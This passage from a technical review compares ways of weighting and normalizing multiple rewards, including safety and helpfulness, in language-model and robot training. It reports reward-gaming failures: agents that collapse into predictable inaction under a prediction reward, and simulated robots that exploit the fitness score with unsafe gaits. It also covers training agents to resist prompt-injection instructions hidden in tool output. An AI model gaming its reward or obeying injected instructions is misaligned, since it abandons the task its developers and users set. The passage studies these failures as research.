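The studies fixed the weights of different penalties, which may be why they seem to reach opposite conclusions about fixed weights. With R − 2C, a response with a cost of −5 scores 8 points more than an equally helpful one with a cost of −1, although both are safe, so training keeps trading helpfulness for extra safety. CS-RLHF stops rewarding extra safety once the average cost meets the limit, and Safe RLHF achieves something similar by lowering λ. A fixed weight could easily work badly in the formula that Dai and colleagues tested and well in the one that Pandit and colleagues prefer.

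The sizes of the weights are not comparable either. With costs between 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.5, a weight of 30 can subtract at most 15 points of reward. Safe RLHF's costs have no upper bound, so a weight of 10 subtracts 50 points from a response with a cost of 5. Safe RLHF also used different limits. It required an average cost of at most 0 in the first round and, to add a margin of safety, at most −3 in the next two.

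The teams also judged safety differently. GPT-4 judged the results for the seven fixed weights, while people judged those for Pandit and colleagues' four combinations. The prompts for the human judgments came from a collection that Pandit's team had built to include jailbreaks. The two teams also reported different accuracy for Safe RLHF's cost model. Dai and colleagues report that it classified between 84.5 and 95.6 percent of responses correctly, depending on the round. Pandit and colleagues found that it misclassified 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe and was 57.8 percent accurate overall. The gap is so large that the teams probably used different data or ran the model differently.

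Pandit and colleagues trace the problem to the rankings. Five responses to a prompt give ten pairs to compare but only five safety labels. If people repeatedly rank one safe answer as slightly more harmful than another, the comparisons can lead the cost model to give the first answer a cost above zero, even though it is labeled safe. When this happens, a higher safety weight teaches the language model to avoid harmless answers.

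### Making a sum require both qualities

Another approach keeps the sum but transforms each reward before adding it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed

u = Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ^ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

rᵢ is the reward for quality i, and rᵢ^ref is the reward of a reference answer that counts as good enough. Training a reward model on comparisons usually means treating σ(r₁ − r₂) as the probability that people prefer the first answer to the second, so each σ in the formula is the probability that the response beats the reference on that quality. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. If judgments of different qualities are independent for a given prompt and response, u is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every quality.

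The table follows Wang and colleagues' example, taking the two qualities to be helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Response | Beats helpfulness reference | Beats harmlessness reference | Sum of raw rewards above the references | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Unbalanced | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

Training on the raw sum favours neither response, but training on the transformed sum with a drift penalty of strength 1 multiplies the balanced response's probability relative to the other's by about 1.8.

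The transform changes how much a gain in one reward counts relative to a gain in the other. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which is 0.55 for the unbalanced response's helpfulness and 0.01 for its harmlessness. A small gain in the helpfulness reward therefore raises the combined score 55 times as much as an equal gain in the harmlessness reward. As with the geometric mean, further gains in a strong quality do little to compensate for a weak one.

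The formula has no explicit weights, but the references have a similar effect, since raising the reference for one quality makes that quality count for more. Wang and colleagues used refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the harmlessness reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt and used the reward at the 85th percentile.

The experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2, trained with different penalties for drifting from the starting model. The transformed sum gave substantially better results at every level of drift, as scored by a judge model not used in training. Models trained on the raw sum usually lost on either helpfulness or harmlessness, and got worse when they drifted far from the starting model. The comparison counted improvement on both qualities together, which is what the transform is designed to produce, so a developer willing to accept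 a loss on one quality for a large gain on the other might see a smaller advantage.

### Giving more weight to decisive rules

Safety itself often consists of many rules, such as avoiding discrimination and protecting privacy, and their scores also need weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, introduced a method called ENCORE that sets the weights from the *entropy* of each rule's ratings. Entropy is low when most ratings take the same few values and high when they spread evenly. If Hₖ is the entropy of rule k's ratings, its weight is

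wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−Hⱼ/τ).

In this formula, τ controls how much the weights differ. At the default value of 2, a rule with an entropy of 1 gets about 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2.

ENCORE relies on a correlation between the entropy of a safety rule's ratings and the rule's accuracy. Li and colleagues had a language model rate responses on ten safety rules and checked how often each rule favoured the response that people preferred. Rules whose ratings had higher entropy were less accurate, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on two datasets. They also proved that if an uninformative rule's weight starts near zero, it stays near zero during training. But a rule with high entropy isn't necessarily uninformative, because it could spread its ratings evenly and still rank every pair correctly. The case for ENCORE therefore depends on the correlation holding for new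 rules and raters.

On the safety tasks of RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher, ENCORE was 88.5 percent accurate. Accuracy was 85.5 percent with equal weights, 84.2 percent with random weights and 86.0 percent with weights set by a small trained network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4 to 91.9 percent. On the others, the difference was 2 points or less. Li and colleagues did not train a language model on the improved reward, and all ten of their rules concern safety, so the result provides little evidence about how to weigh safety against capability.

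### When the weights hardly matter

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) found even smaller effects in models trained as *agents*, which carry out tasks using software tools. Their reward combines scores for safe tool choices, safe tool inputs, safe final responses, and helpfulness. They compared fixed weights with weights that a language model wrote for each task. In the fixed scheme, helpfulness has no weight on harmful tasks and two thirds of the total on harmless ones.

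Across three models, the fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, while tool-use scores differed by at most 1 point. Both sets of weights were sensible, so the comparison doesn't show what very bad weights would do.

Removing a whole score from the reward had larger effects. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Score removed from the reward | Measured safety | Tool-use ability |
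|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Safe responses | 72.1 | Almost unchanged |
| Safe choice of tools | 78.4 | Almost unchanged |
| Safe tool inputs | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| Helpfulness | Slightly higher | 77.4 |

What this reward measured mattered more than the exact balance. The table also shows that a training reward and a selection score can lead to different choices of model. Loye and colleagues keep the score for safe tool inputs in the reward because it helps the model use tools reliably. But a search that averaged measured safety and tool-use ability would choose the model trained without that score, by 83.0 to 81.8. It would make the same choice at any safety weight above 0.38.

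Earlier papers had defended plain sums in *multi-task learning*, where one network learns several tasks at once. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding the tasks' losses matched or beat more complicated balancing algorithms when standard techniques were used to stabilize training. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion after comparing such algorithms with weighted sums with tuned weights. Hu and colleagues' proof about small networks was partly a reply to this work.

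Changing the weights on safety and helpfulness may also move a model along the trade-off between them without improving that trade-off. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on simulated agent tasks. Plaut used *direct preference optimization*, which learns from pairs of better and worse attempts without a separate reward model, to train for safety, for helpfulness, for one after the other, and for the average of the two. With safety plotted against helpfulness, all the results fell near one downward-sloping line, which accounted for 77 percent of the variance. Training on the average also gave a result on that line, even though the training data included attempts that were both safe and helpful.

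The weights in that average probably did not cause the problem. Both scores ran from 0 to 3, and Plaut kept only pairs whose averages differed by at least 2. The preferred attempt in each pair must therefore have scored at least 1 point higher on both safety and helpfulness, so any positive weights would have produced the same preference. Plaut notes that training methods designed for several objectives might do better.

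If a search had to choose among models like these, a small change in the weights could move its choice from one end of the front to the other, because the front is nearly straight.

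## Experiments on normalizing several rewards in reinforcement learning

When a training reward is the sum of several weighted rewards, a weight may not have the effect its size suggests, because the learning algorithm can rescale the total. GRPO, a common method for training language models, rescales it separately for each prompt. The spread of rewards within a small group of responses therefore affects how much each reward counts in training, much as the spread of candidates' scores affects a metric's effective weight in a ranking.

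### GRPO with several rewards

GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares them with one another. With k rewards, it works as follows.

1. For each response i, add the weighted rewards: Rᵢ = w₁r₁ᵢ + … + wₖrₖᵢ.
2. Calculate the response's *advantage*, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (sd(R) + ε). The mean and standard deviation cover only this group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
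3. Make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Larger advantages cause larger changes.

Suppose one response to a mathematics problem is correct but too long, and another is short but wrong. With weights of 1 on correctness and 0.5 on length, their totals are 1 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.354, and the advantages are about +0.71 and −0.71. Lowering the length weight to 0.1 changes the totals to 1 and 0.1 but leaves the advantages the same. Raising it to 1.5 reverses their signs but not their size. The length weight therefore affects only which response gets the positive advantage, because, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, dividing by the standard deviation of two rewards keeps only the sign of their difference.

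In larger groups, the weight has a more gradual effect. If a third response is both correct and short, lowering the length weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the first response's advantage from 0 to 0.48. But the reward that varies most still has the most influence on the total. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identified this bias and tried to correct it by reweighting rewards according to their variance.

### Normalizing each reward before adding

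In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO discards information when it normalizes the total reward. In their example, two responses are scored on two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward, the totals are (0, 1) when the second earns one and (0, 2) when it earns both. GRPO gives advantages of (−0.71, 0.71) in both cases, although the second response is better in the latter. Totals of (1, 2) also give these advantages.

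Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the weighted results. It then normalizes the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Before this last step, (0, 1) still gives advantages of ±0.71, but (0, 2) gives ±1.41. In the earlier example of a long correct answer and a short wrong one, the advantages are ±0.35 with a length weight of 0.5 and ±0.64 with a weight of 0.1, so the weight now affects the size of the advantages as well as which answer is favored.

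GDPO can lose information too. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. All three totals are 1, so the GRPO advantages are zero and provide no learning signal. GDPO calculates non-zero advantages for each reward, but they are exact opposites, so with equal weights they also add up to zero.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on *tool calling*, in which a model writes commands for other software, and on mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer. The tool-calling results are averages of five runs. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition.

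| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |

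Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer over-long answers in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. On coding problems with three rewards, pass rates were almost the same, and GDPO's programs had slightly fewer bugs.

Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect at first, changing the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, GDPO's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. With this condition in place, lowering the weight steadily relaxed the length limit, as intended.

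Other work found less benefit from GDPO. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5B model on another tool-calling dataset. On new prompts, GDPO beat GRPO only with three rewards (0.446 to 0.397). GRPO scored slightly higher with two rewards (0.479 to 0.474) and with four (about 0.519 to 0.516). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training, lists four GDPO-style runs that failed to beat a single gated reward. It concludes that normalizing every reward diluted the signal for correctness. This evidence is weaker because one run was unstable and another ran out of memory.

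### How a weight can cancel

Dividing by the spread can remove a weight entirely. Suppose the reward is a score for completing a task plus λ times a secondary score s. If every response in a group fails the task, they all get the same task score C, so

Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ.

Subtracting the mean removes C and leaves λ(sᵢ − mean(s)). The standard deviation of the totals is λ × sd(s), so λ cancels:

Aᵢ = (sᵢ − mean(s)) / sd(s).

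If four failed responses have secondary scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, whether λ is 1 or 0.01. The weight affects these advantages only when λ is so small that ε matters.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this with language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Success earned 10 points and failure none. A secondary reward, equal to λ times the change in prediction accuracy from one step to the next, encouraged agents to predict what they would observe next. Over a whole attempt, the secondary reward could add or subtract at most λ, which at λ = 0.1 was one percent of the reward for success.

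Wang tried λ values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. All three runs collapsed, ending with success rates between 0 and 1 percent. In groups where every attempt failed, the largest advantages had magnitudes between 7.2 and 9.1, with no trend across the λ values. They could get this large because the software treated each step of each attempt as a separate group member, giving up to 200 members. In a group of four, no advantage can exceed 1.5.

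The collapse reinforced itself because agents that learned to stay in predictable situations succeeded less often, which produced more groups in which only prediction varied. Eventually the agents predicted perfectly but completed no tasks. Wang compares this to the "dark room" problem, the question of why a creature that avoids surprise wouldn't stay in a dark room.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Final success rate |
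|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward added | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, each reward normalized separately | 31.2% |
| Prediction reward, ignoring groups where all attempts fail | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the spread | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division by the spread | 52.6% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still did not help. Most rows come from single runs, and each average has a standard error of about 3 points, so the small differences are weak evidence. The division could also amplify the groups' penalty for invalid actions, but standard GRPO had the same penalty and did not collapse.

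Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, avoided the collapse because λ still multiplies the secondary reward after that normalization. But if every group in a batch fails the task, GDPO's final normalization across the batch cancels λ too.

Cancellation does not make every small reward dangerous. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, success fell to 23.4 percent but training did not collapse. Agents could influence the prediction reward by making their surroundings more predictable, but they could not learn to control the noise.

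### A safety reward that does not vary

The same formula implies that, as in a ranking of finished candidates, a safety score has no effect at any weight if it is the same for the whole group, because subtracting the mean removes it. For example, if all eight responses to a harmful request are unsafe, a helpfulness reward would reinforce the most helpful one, and a larger safety weight would not prevent this. GDPO has the same limitation because it also subtracts each reward's group mean.

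This is an inference about combined rewards, but there is direct evidence that safety scores often do not vary. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with a safety reward of 0 or 1. Half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe and gave no signal. If a model responds safely to a prompt with probability p, the chance that a group of G independent responses contains both kinds is

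1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If each response is safe with probability p, a group of eight has a more than 99 percent chance of containing both safe and unsafe responses when p is 0.5, but a less than 8 percent chance when p is 0.01. The safety reward is therefore least informative on the prompts where the model most needs to improve. It is also uninformative when the model is almost always safe, but then there is little left to learn.

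Chen and colleagues' method includes training on a written safe response to each harmful prompt, which gives the model a safe example to learn from even when all its own responses are unsafe. For Qwen3-4B, they averaged the harmful-response rates on three benchmarks with the over-refusal rate on a fourth. The average was 22.6 percent before training, 24.9 percent after ordinary GRPO and 1.7 percent after their method. The method also changed the rewards and filtered the responses, so the written responses may not account for all of the improvement.

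Another option is to normalize across the whole batch, as Olaleye and colleagues do. A group of entirely unsafe responses would then score below the batch average on safety, so the safety weight would affect their advantages. But responses to easy prompts would tend to get positive advantages just because the prompts are easy.

### Allowing for correlated rewards

GDPO's stronger signal for earning both rewards makes sense if the rewards measure different things, but it amounts to double counting if one reward nearly duplicates the other. Two later methods try to account for this overlap.

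*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts from the variance of the total reward, which is the sum of the variances and covariances of its parts. In the paper's example, two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, while a third is almost unrelated to them but varies much more. The third reward's variance is 14.17 out of a total of 15.55, or about 91 percent, so GRPO's divisor hardly reflects the strong correlation between the first two.

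CorrGRPO replaces each covariance in the divisor with a correlation, which does not depend on scale:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (√(sum of all pairwise correlations) + ε).

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1, or is counted as 0 if the reward is constant in the group. In the example, the divisor falls from 3.94 to 2.32, so every advantage in the group becomes 1.7 times as large. The numerator stays the same, so the third reward still largely determines which responses training reinforces. CorrGRPO changes only each group's weight relative to other groups.

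The table compares the methods on Liu and colleagues' example, leaving out GDPO's final normalization across the batch. In the last column, λ is the weight on a secondary reward, and all other rewards are constant in the group.

| Method | Totals (0, 1) | Totals (0, 2) | Effect of λ when only the secondary reward varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | ±0.71 | ±0.71 | None |
| GRPO without division | ±0.5 | ±1 | Proportional |
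| GDPO | ±0.71 | ±1.41 | Proportional |
| CorrGRPO | ±0.5 | ±0.5 | Proportional |

CorrGRPO gives (0, 1) and (0, 2) the same advantages. Liu and colleagues criticize GRPO for doing this, but Hu and colleagues consider it desirable because duplicating a reward should not double its effect. With only two responses, though, any two rewards that favour the same response have a correlation of 1, even if they measure unrelated qualities. Larger groups give better evidence of whether two rewards overlap.

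Hu and colleagues tested the methods on code generation with seven rewards, several of which depend on one another. For example, a program must run to pass its tests. CorrGRPO had the highest average pass rate at all four model sizes. With the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, it scored 51.5 percent, compared with 48.9 for GDPO and 47.3 for GRPO. Using CorrGRPO's divisor in GDPO's final step slightly lowered GDPO's average, to 48.2 percent.

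Olaleye and colleagues' method, *whitened advantage summation*, also changes the balance between rewards. It converts the normalized rewards into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards, and applies the chosen weights to those components. The resulting weights on the normalized rewards are Σ^(−1/2)w, where w is the vector of chosen weights and Σ is the rewards' correlation matrix.

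These final weights can be negative. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, the method penalizes the second reward whenever their correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²).

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold correlation is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with these weights, the rewards for correct answers and correct formatting had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training, which would make the final weights 2.94 and −2.01. Consistent with the negative weight, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy kept rising. The threshold follows from algebra, so it would apply equally to a lightly weighted safety reward that rose and fell with helpfulness. How far safety fell would depend on how easily the model could give it up.

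On tool calling, whitening achieved a higher weighted training reward than GDPO in all seven runs with three rewards and all three runs with four. However, it did not improve accuracy on new prompts. With three rewards, accuracy was 0.438 for whitening and 0.446 for GDPO, and with four, whitening was about 0.03 lower. With two rewards, whitening was worse than GDPO even in training. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of whitening, because the method also normalizes across the batch, while GDPO first normalizes within each group.

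Olaleye and colleagues explain that the right method depends on what the weights mean. If the weights specify how much one raw reward is worth relative to another, developers don't need to correct for correlation and should add the rewards before normalizing, as GRPO and CorrGRPO do. GDPO instead divides each weight by that reward's spread on the prompt, so that rewards with small numerical ranges can still affect the total alongside those with larger ranges. Whitening suits a developer who wants each weight to apply only to the part of a reward that doesn't overlap with the others.

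### When dividing by the spread helps

Removing the division rescued Wang's agents, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that it also helped when a reward model gave noisy scores on a continuous scale. If two responses of equal quality score 3.01 and 3.02, dividing by the spread gives them the same advantages as scores of 1 and 5, so the update treats noise as a real difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that the minimum error in GRPO's estimated update is inversely proportional to a prompt's reward variance, all else equal.

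Without the division, Li and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model won 52.6 percent of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, up from 48.7, and 68.1 percent on a creative-writing test, up from 61.1. On math problems with exact rewards of 0 or 1, the division made little difference.

Liu and colleagues got a very different result on tool calling. When they removed the division from GRPO, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only about 1 point, but the share of its responses in the correct format fell from 76.3 percent to zero. The format reward ranged from 0 to 1 and the correctness reward from −3 to 3. In groups where correctness did not vary, the division probably amplified differences in format enough for the model to learn from them. The amplification that ruined Wang's agents may have helped here because following the format did not stop the model from completing the task.

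### Tests with a safety reward

Three of these studies trained models on a safety reward. Chen and colleagues used a safety reward alone on harmful prompts, and the other two studies combined one with a reward for usefulness. The rewards in the GDPO, Dark Room, whitening and diversity experiments measured things like correctness, format, length and variety, so those experiments don't show how the same methods would affect harmful answers or over-refusal.

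Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on agents that had to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. The agents earned one point for completing the task and one for resisting the attack. They trained in the AgentDojo environment, and InjecAgent served as a separate test. Joint accuracy counts a case only if the attack fails, and then averages task success with and without the attack.

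| Model | Training | Joint accuracy, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 60.1% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| | CorrGRPO | 89.6% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 84.5% | 0.3% | 13.5% |
| | CorrGRPO | 86.0% | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 80.3% | 2.1% | 13.9% |
| | CorrGRPO | 79.6% | 1.5% | 8.0% |

CorrGRPO consistently reduced attack success on InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, a search that ranked models by joint accuracy would select CorrGRPO for the two smaller sizes and GRPO for the largest, while ranking by attack success would reverse the choice at every size. Both rewards had the same range and weight, so differences in scale probably explain little of CorrGRPO's effect. Some of the effect may come from no longer dividing by the spread of the total reward. The comparison did not include GDPO.

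Like other sums, GDPO lets a high score on one reward make up for a low score on another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this in *GD²PO*. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes a similar criticism of GDPO and calls it a form of implicit reward weighting. The strict version of GD²PO ignores any response that is above its group's average on one reward and below it on another. A milder version ignores only responses whose weighted advantages largely cancel out. GD²PO beat both GRPO and GDPO on tool calling and on a task that combined helpfulness with safety.

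Under the strict version, the two rewards never conflict on the remaining responses, so no choice of positive weights can change whether training encourages or discourages them. The filter would exclude an unusually helpful but unsafe answer, whereas GDPO with a large enough safety weight would discourage it.

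## Automated searches for reward functions

A reward-function search trains a controller, or policy, on each reward function it writes and ranks the results by a separate fitness score. The search can change the weights inside each reward function, but a person sets any weights in the fitness score beforehand.

Most published examples involve simulated robots, where safety means not falling, crashing or straining the motors. Refusing harmful requests is a very different problem, but a combined score selects candidates in the same way.

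### How one number decides which ideas survive

In the Eureka search by Ma and colleagues, only the best of each round's 16 reward functions goes into GPT-4's next prompt. At most four of the 80 candidates in a five-round search can therefore influence later ones. A reward function that comes a close second has no further influence, even if it produces a gentler movement.

Along with the winner's score, GPT-4 receives a *reward reflection*, which lists how the fitness score and each component of the winning reward changed during training. If a component barely changed, GPT-4 can rewrite or remove it. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness values, the average normalized score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 percent. But the reflection covers only components that the winning reward already has, so if that reward has no penalty for jerky movement, the reflection contains no measure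 of jerkiness.

Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks, as measured by the fitness functions the search had optimized. Another experiment replaced Eureka's automatic reflection with a person's written comments on the movement of a simulated humanoid learning to run. The resulting runner was a little slower than the one from the original search, so a search that ranked the two by speed would have rejected it. But its gait was safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

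### The method in 2026

Later searches mostly changed how they use earlier results. *RF-Agent* arranges its reward functions in a tree and chooses which branch to extend by calculating

normalized fitness + λ × (bonus for rarely tried branches + the language model's rating of the idea).

The rating helps early on, when most candidates score close to zero, and λ shrinks as the search proceeds. Each branch's total is itself a combined score that uses min-max scaling. If the fitness values range from 0.4 to 0.6, a lead of 0.1 adds 0.5 to a branch's total. If one failed candidate extends the range down to 0, the same lead adds only 0.17, so the other two terms have more influence.

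In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) replaced the fixed selection rule with a language-model agent. Their system, ARBO, stores every candidate with its score, training curves and error messages, and the agent searches these files before writing the next batch. They compared ARBO with five other searches on ten two-handed manipulation tasks, allowing each search up to 128 reward functions per task.

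| Search | What it builds on | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ARBO | Whatever the agent selects from the full history | 91.8% |
| Eureka | The best candidate of the previous round | 79.2% |
| ShinkaEvolve | A parent chosen by score, plus other strong examples | 74.1% |
| RF-Agent | A branch of the tree | 70.7% |
| REvolve | Parents chosen by score from a population | 65.5% |
| R* | The best candidate so far, or two parents chosen by rank | 64.0% |

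Eureka's simple rule did better on average than the other four, which were more elaborate. The comparison uses the highest score recorded during each search, so luck may have inflated all the scores. On traffic-signal control, where feedback arrives at every step, all the methods ended with nearly the same score.

ARBO's agent can build on a low-scoring candidate if that candidate's records look promising, but the search still returns the candidate with the highest score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can score well through unnatural movements that do not show up in text records.

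### A safety instruction in the prompt

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adapted Eureka to produce controllers for real robots. In simulation, a robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally. Selection then favours reward functions without safety terms, because those terms slow the robot down.

They tested this on a small four-legged robot that was supposed to run at 2 metres per second. The fitness score depended only on its forward speed, v. At each time step the robot earned

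exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25),

which is 1 at the target speed and falls toward zero on either side. One version of the prompt gave GPT-4 only the target speed. The other added that the policy would run on a real robot, so the torso should stay level and at a set height, and the legs should move smoothly and stay within their joint limits.

| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
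| With the safety instruction | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Without it | 1.83 m/s | 0.0 m/s |

Without the instruction, the robot learned to run with three feet and a hip dragging on the ground. On the real track it fell on its face at the starting line. Ranking by fitness score would still favour this robot, because at a steady 1.83 metres per second it would earn 0.89 per time step, compared with 0.70 at 1.70 metres per second.

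Ma and colleagues addressed safety in this search through the prompt, without adding a safety metric to the fitness score. They wanted to avoid adding safety terms to a finished reward by hand, because a safety term that is too large can make a robot overly cautious. They expected GPT-4 to balance the reward terms better if it considered them all from the start.

GPT-4 wrote reward functions with different structures for the two prompts. Without the safety instruction, the final reward was a weighted sum of forward speed and two small penalties, for abrupt changes in the motor commands and for rotation. With the instruction, the final reward was the product of five terms, for speed, height, orientation, smoothness and joint limits. The joint-limit term acted as a gate, because it was zero whenever a joint exceeded its limit, which made the whole reward zero at that moment.

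The instruction changes which reward functions GPT-4 proposes but not how the search ranks them. If one of the 16 candidates in a round had weaker safety terms but trained a policy that ran closer to the target speed, the search would still select it. The test also compared only one final reward function from each version of the prompt. The method did not always leave the weights to GPT-4. For the harder task of balancing on a yoga ball, the prompt advised keeping the weights on safety terms small and suggested about 0.00001 for any penalty on motor torque.

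### Giving the language model several metrics

Another approach is to report several metrics to the language model and have it choose what to change. *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes ERFSL, a system that does this for requirements users can state as numbers. The test task was to control simulated mobile agents that had to collect data before it overflowed, avoid collisions, stay inside a boundary and save energy.

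1. GPT-4o writes a separate reward component for each requirement.
2. A second prompt, the "reward critic", checks each component and corrects its code.
3. GPT-4o estimates the typical size of each component and proposes five sets of weights that put them on a similar scale.
4. The system trains a policy with each set, and GPT-4o summarizes the training logs.
5. GPT-4o raises or lowers particular weights, combines successful changes and proposes five new sets.

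The search succeeds when one of the sets produces a policy that meets the user's requirements. It treats these requirements as pass/fail conditions and has no combined fitness score. Two of the first five sets produced policies on the Pareto front, one favouring timely data collection and the other low energy use. Xie and colleagues give no formula for choosing between them, so the user has to decide.

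One test of the weight search started with an energy penalty 500 times too large. GPT-4o needed an average of 5.2 rounds to recover, over five repetitions. It first changed the weight by a factor of five, then took larger steps when that proved too slow, and smaller ones as the policy improved. GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, needed 8.6 rounds. These results show that a language model can correct a badly wrong weight when it is given information about which requirement is failing.

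Changing weights doesn't help when the reward itself is wrong. The researchers reversed the sign of the collision penalty so that it rewarded collisions. The critic found the mistake by checking that component alone. A search modelled on Eureka, which revised the whole reward function at once, adjusted only the weights.

*EvoNav* (2026) searches in three stages for reward functions that help robots move through crowds. The first stage requires no training. It ranks recorded robot paths by success first, then progress, then collisions. Each candidate reward also ranks the paths, and its score is the average rank correlation between the two rankings. In the second stage, the system trains small policies on the eight surviving rewards, and the language model revises each reward based on its policy's results. The third stage repeats this with full-sized policies.

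At the end of both the second and third stages, the language model ranks the candidates using all the metrics together, without stated weights. The listed metrics are success rate, navigation time, path length, the share of time spent in people's predicted paths, and distance from people. Collision rate is not listed. Success rate partly covers it, since a collision ends the attempt, but running out of time lowers the success rate just as much, so these metrics cannot fully distinguish a robot that hits people from one that is too slow.

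In tests where people's behaviour varied randomly, the collision rate was 4.5 percent for EvoNav, 10.0 percent for Eureka and 7.9 percent for CrowdNav++, a method with a hand-written reward. EvoNav also had the highest success rate. But its robot spent 7.7 percent of the time in people's predicted paths, compared with 4.2 percent for CrowdNav++, and came slightly closer to people on average. Someone who cared mainly about keeping a comfortable distance might have chosen differently. With a weighted sum, they could change the weights and rank the candidates again. With EvoNav, they would have to give the language model new instructions, and they couldn't calculate beforehand how its choice would change.

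### The winner's curse

When a search keeps the candidate with the highest measured score, that candidate usually scores lower when measured again. This effect is called the *winner's curse*. Each measurement is a candidate's true score plus random error, which may come from the test questions or from luck in training. Picking the highest measurement favours candidates whose errors happened to be positive, even when each measurement is correct on average.

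Suppose N candidates are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with standard error σ. The highest score then exceeds that candidate's true value by c(N) × σ on average, where c(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Candidates | 3 | 16 | 80 | 150 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c(N) | 0.85 | 1.77 | 2.43 | 2.65 | 3.24 |

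The highest-scoring of 150 equally good candidates is expected to score about 2.6 standard errors above its true value. If the standard error is 2 points, a search can appear to gain more than 5 points without improving anything.

The problem is smaller when candidates really differ. If their true scores are also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, the expected overstatement is

c(N) × σ² / √(σ² + τ²).

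For 150 candidates, this is about 1.9 standard errors when τ equals σ and about 0.8 when τ is three times as large.

A combined score inherits noise from all its parts. If the errors in different metrics are independent, the error variance of a weighted sum is

w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₖ²σₖ².

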